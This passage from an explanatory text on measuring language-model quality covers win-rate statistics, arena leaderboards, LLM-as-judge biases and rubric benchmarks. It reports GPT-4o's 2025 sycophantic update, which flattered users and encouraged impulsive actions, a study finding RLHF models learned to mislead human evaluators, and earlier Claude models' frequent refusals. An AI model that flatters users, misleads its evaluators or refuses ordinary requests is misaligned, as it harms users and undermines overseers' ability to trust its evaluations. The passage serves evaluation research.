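The formula assumes that the votes are independent. If five people each vote on the same 100 prompts, the evaluator also has 500 votes, but people who read the same two answers tend to agree. If they always agreed, the evaluator would in effect have only 100 votes, and the margin would be 9.8 points instead of 4.4. Because they agree only some of the time, the actual margin is between those two figures.

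Indirect comparisons are also less precise. Suppose one checkpoint wins 55% of 500 votes against the reference model, and another wins 51% of a separate 500. The four-point difference has a margin of error of about six points, so the evaluator can't tell which checkpoint is better. Having voters compare the two checkpoints directly would give a more precise result with the same number of votes.

These margins of error do not account for a poor choice of prompts or voters. A million votes on programming questions would give a very precise win rate, but it might be a poor guide to which model people prefer for career advice.

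### Ratings for many models

With dozens of models, simply averaging each one's win rate would reward those that happened to face weak opponents. Evaluators instead fit the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes at once. On the scale that public leaderboards use, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the models' ratings. A 55% win rate is equivalent to a lead of 35 points. On 500 votes, the interval for that lead runs from about 4 to 66 points.

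The formula also applies to pairs of models that were never compared directly, because leads add up. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, A leads C by 140.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that must hold for such ratings to be reliable: the votes are a fair sample for every model, preferences do not run in a circle, and a chain of comparisons links every model to every other.

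### Chatbot Arena and its correction for style

The best-known ratings of this kind come from Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. By 21 August 2026, the text leaderboard drew on more than 7.9 million votes for 394 models, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News. The table shows part of the ranking for 9 to 15 November 2026, from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site ITHome.

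| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 |

The models are closer in rating than their ranks suggest. A lead of 4 points means winning 50.6% of votes, and the top model would beat the tenth only about 54% of the time. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. The order also changes with the task. No OpenAI model is in the top ten for text, but GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on the separate leaderboard for building web pages.

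In 2024, many people were surprised that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena while Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a blog post whose author read through individual votes, points to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to use lists and line breaks, and to Claude's frequent refusals.

In August of that year, the arena's researchers responded with a correction for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimate the effect of length and formatting alongside the ratings. In simplified form, and with r for a rating on the scale of the original Bradley-Terry formula,

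P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ · s)

where s is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and γ is the effect of that difference across all votes. Suppose A's answers are always longer than B's, and A wins 60% of the time. If the votes on all models suggest that so large a difference in length is worth a 60% win rate by itself, the corrected ratings of A and B are equal.

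The correction changed the ranking, which shows that length and formatting correlate with votes but doesn't prove that they caused them. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful advice, in which case correcting for length removes part of what made them better. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extend the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and acknowledge the same difficulty. Cheerful answers might also tend to be better, and ordinary votes can't fully separate the two effects. A corrected rating is best read next to the uncorrected one, since users who like a well-formatted answer are expressing a real preference.

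### Private tests and unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues used about 2 million votes on 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025, to test whether the arena treats all developers alike. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, Google tested 10 versions this way and Meta tested 27. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one provider tested 27 versions and then released a model that ranked second on the leaderboard.

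Picking the highest of several noisy ratings overstates the model's quality. The main dispute is over the size of this effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of ratings in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in.

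The low estimate is about right if the versions are equally good. At a few thousand votes, a rating has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings will be about 11 points too high on average. But developers test versions that differ in quality. If the true ratings of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the top-rated one would be rated about 41 points above the average, and rating it again with new votes would lower that lead by only two or three points.

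LMArena sees such a gain as legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues think it goes to whoever can search hardest for a version that suits the arena's voters. The case of Llama 4 supports their concern. The arena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The ordinary version did much worse when it joined the leaderboard (The Decoder, *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*).

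In a small test, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their models to the arena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 20 points each, a gap at least this large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time, so the test is better evidence that ranks are noisy than that the arena is flawed. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

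The paper also complains that the arena shows some developers' models far more often than others. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of the arena's comparisons, while the figure for the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. More comparisons give a developer more of the voters' prompts, which it can use for training. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also puts the share of open models at 40.9%, and accuses the paper of reporting only 8.8%. The two figures differ mostly because they use different definitions of "open". The paper estimates 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose developers release only the weights, which adds up to nearly the same total as LMArena's.

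To test whether the extra arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an automatic judge, so the experiment does not show how human votes would change. The results do suggest that developers can train a model to do better on the kind of prompt that arena visitors write without making it better in general.

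Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, and LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with.

Arena has since changed its rules, though less than its critics wanted. Singh and colleagues asked it to limit private tests, for example to three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several versions and withdraw them, but marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release. Arena (2026) also requires developers who publish a score before release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model that was tested.

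### Voters who prefer the wrong answer

Even in a perfectly run vote, people may choose a wrong answer, because many prompts ask for something the voter doesn't know and checking takes longer than voting. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji wrote deliberately flawed answers with the help of a language model and had crowd workers and experts compare them. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. An evaluator who relied on such ratings would favour a fluent model that makes things up over a terse, accurate one.

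A model trained on people's approval can learn to get approval without being correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that people made more errors judging a model's answers after RLHF, although the answers were not correct more often. A rise in win rate after RLHF may therefore partly reflect more persuasive mistakes.

Giving voters more time, reference material or relevant expertise should reduce such errors, but each vote would cost more. In 2026, Arena instead added a factuality measure to its text and search leaderboards. It checks the verifiable claims in an answer, so readers can see accuracy next to popularity. This helps less with career advice, which contains few checkable claims.

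### Disagreement behind an average

Voters may also disagree without any of them being wrong, which limits how high a win rate can go. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers were equally hard to judge, each contractor would have sided with the majority view about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A model that wrote the majority's favourite answer to every prompt would then have a win rate of only 84%. Win rates from voters who often disagree understate how consistently one model is better, and two studies with different voters can report different win rates for the same pair of models.

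An average can also hide a split between groups. Suppose model A gives blunt career advice and model B gives warm encouragement.

| | Share of voters | Share who prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 75% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 25% |
| All voters | 100% | 55% |

A's overall win rate is 55%, as in the earlier example, but here no voter is nearly indifferent. If group 2 made up 60% of the voters instead, A's win rate would be 45% and B would rank first, even though neither model had changed.

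With only one vote from each person, an evaluator can't tell this case from one in which everyone slightly prefers A. Telling them apart requires knowing something about the voters or collecting enough votes from each person to see stable tastes. Even a small group has to supply many votes, because 100 votes from one group leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The preference margins that Imai and colleagues used to compare groups are one way to avoid collecting so many votes, but they score stored answers.

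When preferences split this way, a single model tuned to the majority's taste will serve group 2 badly, and a compromise may please neither group much. Letting users choose a tone could serve both, but a test of the default settings would not show the benefit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many of these problems occurred together when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

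The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in normal use by tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No evaluation that could have delayed the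 launch measured it either. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

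In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who asks whether to quit a job may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises the plan, and months later regret having quit. A larger A/B test would not have fixed this, because it would only have estimated the same immediate reaction more precisely.

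OpenAI published no figures from its tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version or whether more detailed data would have revealed the problem. The company has an obvious interest in how people see the episode, but it admitted, against that interest, that it overruled its own testers. It has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and adding sycophancy tests to its review.

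## Language models as judges

Collecting thousands of human votes on every checkpoint would be slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model compare the answers instead. On some tasks, these LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. But they have biases that preference tuning can exploit.

### From two answers to a win rate

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe the basic procedure. The evaluator sends the judge instructions, the user's question and two answers labelled A and B. Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order and length. The judge writes a short explanation, then a machine-readable code for A, B or a tie.

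For the career prompt, the evaluator would ask the judge twice, once with the tuned model's answer first and once with it second. The tuned model wins only if the judge picks its answer both times. If the verdict changes with the order, the result is a tie. Suppose the tuned model wins on 48 of 100 prompts, loses on 32 and ties on the other 20. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of 58%. Asking once per prompt in random order takes half as many judgments and also favours neither model on average.

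The judge can also grade one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. With ten models, comparing every pair takes 45 judgments per prompt, while grading each answer takes ten. Zheng and colleagues warn that grades may miss small differences between answers and may change more than comparisons do from one judge to another.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) write in *Style Outweighs Substance* that many papers on preference tuning reported mainly or only the results of judged tests such as these three. The last row of the table shows how many pairs among 20 leading models of early 2024 each test could separate, meaning that the two models' margins of error did not overlap.

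| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80, each with a follow-up | 805 | 500 |
| What the judge does | Grades each answer from 1 to 10 | Compares it with GPT-4 Turbo's answer | Compares it with an early GPT-4's answer, in both orders |
| Final score | Average of 160 grades | Win rate | Win rate |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Pairs of models separated | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |

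MT-Bench covers eight kinds of task, including writing, mathematics and role play. In one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then, in a follow-up, rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

AlpacaEval's prompts resemble what people typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Its judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to preference tuning, used AlpacaEval 2 with its default judge prompt.

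To build Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of the seven and sampled the rest evenly across 250 topics. The judge writes its own solution to each prompt before it rates two models' answers on a five-point scale.

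This selection makes differences between models easier to detect, but it favours technical problems. The career prompt requires little domain knowledge or technical accuracy, so it would probably have failed the filter. A high Arena-Hard score is therefore weak evidence that people would like a model's career advice.

### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the original AlpacaEval score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 50% by definition. Telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised this to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

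Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the comparison model's. They fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(y preferred to y_0 | x) = σ(θ + φ · tanh((length of y − length of y_0)/s) + ψ · γ_x)

The first term, θ, is the tested model's overall advantage. The second is the effect of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further length. The third term allows for the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate:

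E[σ(θ + ψ · γ_x)]

Suppose half of a model's answers are 400 characters longer than the comparison model's and the other half are the same length. The judge prefers 70% of the longer answers and 50% of the others, so the raw win rate is 60%. Here s is 200, and tanh(400/200) is 0.96. If the prompts are equally difficult, θ = 0 and φ = 0.88 reproduce both percentages. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(0) = 50%.

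On the real leaderboard, the correction raised the win rate of GPT-4's June 2023 version, which wrote short answers, from 15.8% to 30.2%. The win rate of a Mistral model tuned with DPO, which wrote more than twice as much, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The correction also narrowed the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed versions, whose win rates became 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07).

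Like Chatbot Arena's correction for style, this correction for length can remove a real advantage. Developers can also exploit it by cutting their model's worst answers down to a few characters, so that the formula attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% this way. They added a safeguard to the fitting procedure, which reduced the inflated figure to 12.2%.

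### What the early judges rewarded

Zheng and colleagues measured several other biases in language models used as judges in 2023. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1 on only 24%. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for a bias towards length by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserting a reworded copy of the list that added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time. GPT-4 also made mistakes when judging answers to math problems that it could solve on its own. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when it first solved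 the problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference.

Feuer and colleagues tested how much the substance of an answer affects how language models judge it. They altered every answer of a model that did well on Arena-Hard and had GPT-4o-mini judge the altered answers.

| Change to every answer | Loss in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
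| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalised sarcasm far more heavily than a factual error. Sarcasm is the larger change, since it affects every sentence, while one wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact. But someone who acted on the wrong fact would probably mind it more than the tone.

Four judges also scored style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness alongside their overall verdict. Across the tested models, style had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This does not prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that already favours an answer may also give it a high style score.

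"Style Outweighs Substance" introduces SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, and concludes that judges' preferences do not correlate with these qualities. In a related comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena ratings, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. With only eight models, neither of the lower correlations is clearly different from zero.

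A measure of preference can correlate weakly with knowledge tests and still be sound, since people do not always prefer the more capable model. The weak correlation is a problem when papers use a judged win rate as evidence of better reasoning or less harm, and Feuer and colleagues found several abstracts that did this. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* that even models that give answers without any real content have obtained high win rates.

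### How newer judges perform

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. They used MT-Bench's human votes, pairs from the original RewardBench, and *JudgeBench* (2024), where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Besides the percentage of matching verdicts, they report Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement:

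κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs and guessing would agree on 50%, κ is 0.6.

| Measure | Lowest of the 21 judges | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on MT-Bench, without ties | 79% | 85% |
| κ on MT-Bench | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| κ on JudgeBench | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| κ on RewardBench | 0.62 | 0.90 |
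| Position bias on MT-Bench | 0.002 | 0.192 |
| Verbosity bias on MT-Bench | 0.0004 | 0.010 |

Chance agreement can't fully explain the large gap between the first two rows, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time. If chance agreement is one third, as the paper assumes for three possible verdicts, κ should be 0.77, but the paper reports 0.51. Ties probably account for most of the remaining difference, because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties and κ apparently includes them.

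MT-Bench also does little to distinguish good judges from bad ones. GPT-4 already agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench pairs in 2023. On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-4o chose the correct answer 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ on MT-Bench and one of the lowest on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may therefore be poor at detecting errors.

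Position bias here is the difference between one position's share of wins and 50%. Qwen 3 8B had a position bias of 0.192, so its favoured position won 69% of the time. If an evaluator always put the tuned model in that position, the tuned model would appear to have a large lead over an equally good model. Yet Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again. Repeating a comparison in the same order cannot reveal position bias.

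Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar problem with grades. Two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each graded 300 answers three times. Llama gave the same grade all three times on 97% of the answers and Qwen on 92%, but their grades correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so the result may not apply to judging a modern assistant.

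Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was close to zero for every judge, but they caution that they used only one judge prompt and one measure of the bias. They also switched off the reasoning mode of several judges, which may have made those judges look worse than they are in normal use.

### When the judge changes

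Replacing the judge can change a model's win rate even if the model's answers stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied this using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges. They also tested two other models on some tasks.

No judge was best on all four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading response pairs, accuracy rose from 46% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 62% with the 4-billion-parameter version. But on PandaLM, which covers a wide range of ordinary requests, the 32-billion-parameter version was no better than the smallest. None of the MiniMax upgrades produced a clear improvement.

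The stronger judges were less biased on LLMBar, but still biased. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 32% of pairs for the smallest Qwen3 and on 15% for MiniMax M2.7. When the researchers added harmless padding to answers, the rate of verbosity bias was 55% for the smallest Qwen3 and about 13% for the MiniMax judges. A judge can therefore be susceptible to padding even if its verdicts on ordinary answers correlate little with length.

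*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined why judges disagree. Twenty-one judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, although all of them found the same plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful.

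The judges therefore seem to differ largely in how much weight they give each attribute, like the voters in the previous section who favoured blunt or encouraging career advice. This explanation works less well for factual accuracy, because judges that chose different winners agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64% of the time, compared with about 50% by guessing.

Different judges can produce similar rankings. Mahadik and colleagues, for example, used two judges that mostly agreed on the ranking of DPO settings. But win rates from different judges are not comparable, even on the same prompts.

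### Self-preference and circular results

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers more highly than their quality justifies. A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are better, so Zheng and colleagues compared judges' ratings with people's. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered the data too limited to determine whether the models showed self-preference.

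Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on AlpacaEval. Each row of the table shows four models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, as scored by one judge.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

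All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. But the size of the gaps depended on the judge. Claude's lead over Mistral was 15 points with Claude as the judge, 2 points with Mistral and 8 points with GPT-4 Turbo. Self-preference of that size would not hide a large difference in quality, but it could reverse the order of two similar models.

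A related problem arises when one model family both labels the preference pairs and judges the tuned model. Suppose people prefer detailed career advice to brief advice on 45% of prompts, and the labelling model prefers it on 70%. Training on those labels teaches the tuned model to write detailed advice. A judge with the same preferences then gives it a 70% win rate over the brief original, when people would give it 45%. Each round of training can bring the model closer to the judge's preferences, so comparing two checkpoints of the same model does not cancel out this bias, as it largely would a fixed bias towards one developer's models.

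This could explain a pattern in Feuer and colleagues' experiments with DPO. They tuned three SFT models on UltraFeedback, which has preference labels from GPT-4, and used a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the Arena-Hard judge. The table shows the change in each score, in points.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
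| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judged score rose much more than the other scores in every case. People might also have preferred the new answers, or the models might have learned tastes particular to GPT-4. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no people compared the answers.

### The case for LLM judges

The main argument for LLM judges is their agreement with people. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a labeller 85% of the time, and two labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

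GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with one another if its choices usually match the majority view. The rough calculation that gave 84% for Ouyang and colleagues' contractors implies that, with 81% agreement between labellers, each labeller matches the majority view about 89% of the time. GPT-4 would have to match it about 94% of the time to agree with individual labellers 85% of the time. On these estimates, one GPT-4 judgment was a slightly better guide to the majority view than one labeller's vote.

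Agreement was lower between models of similar quality. It rose from about 70% for the closest pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Checkpoints from one training run are usually similar, so developers often need a judge where it is least reliable. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of prompts. A true win rate of 55% then appears as

0.55 · 0.7 + 0.45 · 0.3 = 52%

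The lead has shrunk from 5 points to 2, and detecting it takes about six times as many prompts. More prompts solve this only if the judge's errors are random. A judge that consistently favours longer answers will give the wrong result however many prompts the test includes.

Judges are also cheap. Arena-Hard costs $20 per model, so a developer could run it on 20 checkpoints for $400, using the same prompts and instructions each time. The results can be useful even for comparing models tuned from the same base, as those from WildBench and Arena-Hard were in the first round of Huang and colleagues' study.

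### Checking a judged result

The most important check is to have people vote on some of the same pairs the judge compared, including pairs from the checkpoints under study. The evaluator can then see how often the judge and the voters disagree, and whether the judge favours one model. Agreement between voters shows how well a judge could reasonably do. On PandaLM, Yang and colleagues' best judge reached a κ of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for the human annotators. On a set of answers to technical questions, the best judge reached 0.62 and the annotators 0.56.

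Human votes can also correct the judge's win rate. Suppose a judge picks the tuned model's response on 58% of 2,000 prompts. On another 300 prompts, the judge picks it 57% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time. Subtracting the five-point difference from 58% gives an estimate of 53%. If the judge and people disagree on 15% of pairs, the margin of error is about 4.9 points, compared with 5.7 for the 300 human votes alone. The judge makes the estimate somewhat more precise, but the number of human votes still limits how precise it can be.

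An evaluator can also use a few hundred votes to adapt the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for the attributes from 256 labels per dataset. This raised agreement with the labels by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points for the four judges tested.

Judging every pair in both orders prevents position bias from favouring one model. The evaluator should also report how often the verdict changes with the order, since a high rate means many comparisons contain little information. Norman and colleagues recommend testing consistency and position bias together, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

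Using several judges makes a result depend less on one model's preferences. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) tested this approach on Arena-Hard prompts. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80% if they always made the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that repeated verdicts from one Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar, so extra votes from the same model added almost nothing. Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would. Reporting each judge's win rate separately is more informative, as is including at least one judge from a different family than the model that labelled the training pairs.

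A null test gives the judge pairs of answers known not to differ. In the simplest version, the two answers are identical, and the judge should call a tie. Usami and colleagues ran this test with two Qwen judges and 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, and neither judge ever preferred one copy. A judge that always declared a tie would also pass, so they then paired each correct answer with a wrong one of similar length. The judges picked the correct answer 82% and 87% of the time with neutral instructions, but only 59% and 79% of the time with stricter instructions, although they still passed the null test.

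A judge can also do well on such pairs on average but poorly on one kind of prompt. In a larger test by Usami and colleagues, another judge met the study's overall standards for both identical and unequal pairs. But on the prompts that tested precise instructions, it picked the correct answer only 38% of the time under the stricter instructions. A judge therefore needs to be checked on the kind of prompt it will be used for, such as requests for career advice.

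## Rubrics, behavioural tests and internal measures

A win rate counts only which answer was chosen in each comparison, so it can't show why a model won. A tuned model may have gained votes by giving better advice, or by agreeing with users and sounding more certain. Some evaluators therefore measure particular qualities separately.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, each worth a number of points. HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to grade health advice. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message. The 262 physicians who helped build it wrote criteria for each conversation, with positive points for what a good answer should contain and negative points for errors and risks. A language model then checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

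Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the scoring rule:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

The model's overall score is its average score across conversations, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose the parent of a two-month-old writes, "My baby has a fever." The rubric and answers below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
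|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs urgent medical care | +10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lists warning signs | +6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says to keep feeding the baby | +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| Score | | 10/25 = 40% | 15/25 = 60% | 17/25 = 68% |

Answer A scores lowest, although it is the only one that gives the crucial advice without recommending a drug that is dangerous for children. The weights could be improved, but in any sum of points, enough minor successes can offset a serious failure.

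Rubrics can also catch problems that voters overlook. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking tasks, bankers compared pairs of documents. When asked afterwards, many admitted that they had missed critical checks, such as whether key spreadsheet values came from formulas or had been typed in. The rubric scores matched the bankers' preferences about accuracy much better than their preferences about formatting, because the rubrics gave accuracy more weight.

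### Agreement with physicians

To test the automatic grader, physicians judged whether answers met 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 grades, which cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Most pairs had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

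GPT-4.1, the original grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, and agreed with them roughly as well as they agreed with one another. Macro F1 averages two scores, one for identifying criteria that are met and one for identifying those that are not. It is more demanding than plain agreement because a grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians on the 77% of cases they marked as met, but would have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

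Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, while 82% depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but were no higher when the medical question had no settled answer. Better-written test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

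These figures cover only the consensus criteria, but most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria it applied were specific to one conversation. Hisada and colleagues' Japanese adaptation of 79 conversations provides some evidence of how consistently physicians judge such criteria. Two physicians independently checked the same answers and agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements (κ = 0.51).

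The adaptation also shows how much a rubric depends on where its users live. A criterion may require a foreign emergency number or penalise a correct statement about a Japanese medicine. Hisada and colleagues used 18 models to compare their version with a plain translation. The models ranked similarly on both versions, but the verdicts differed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text had changed. Grading the same answers again changed 7.3% of verdicts, so random variation explains only part of the difference.

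### Errors that no criterion mentions

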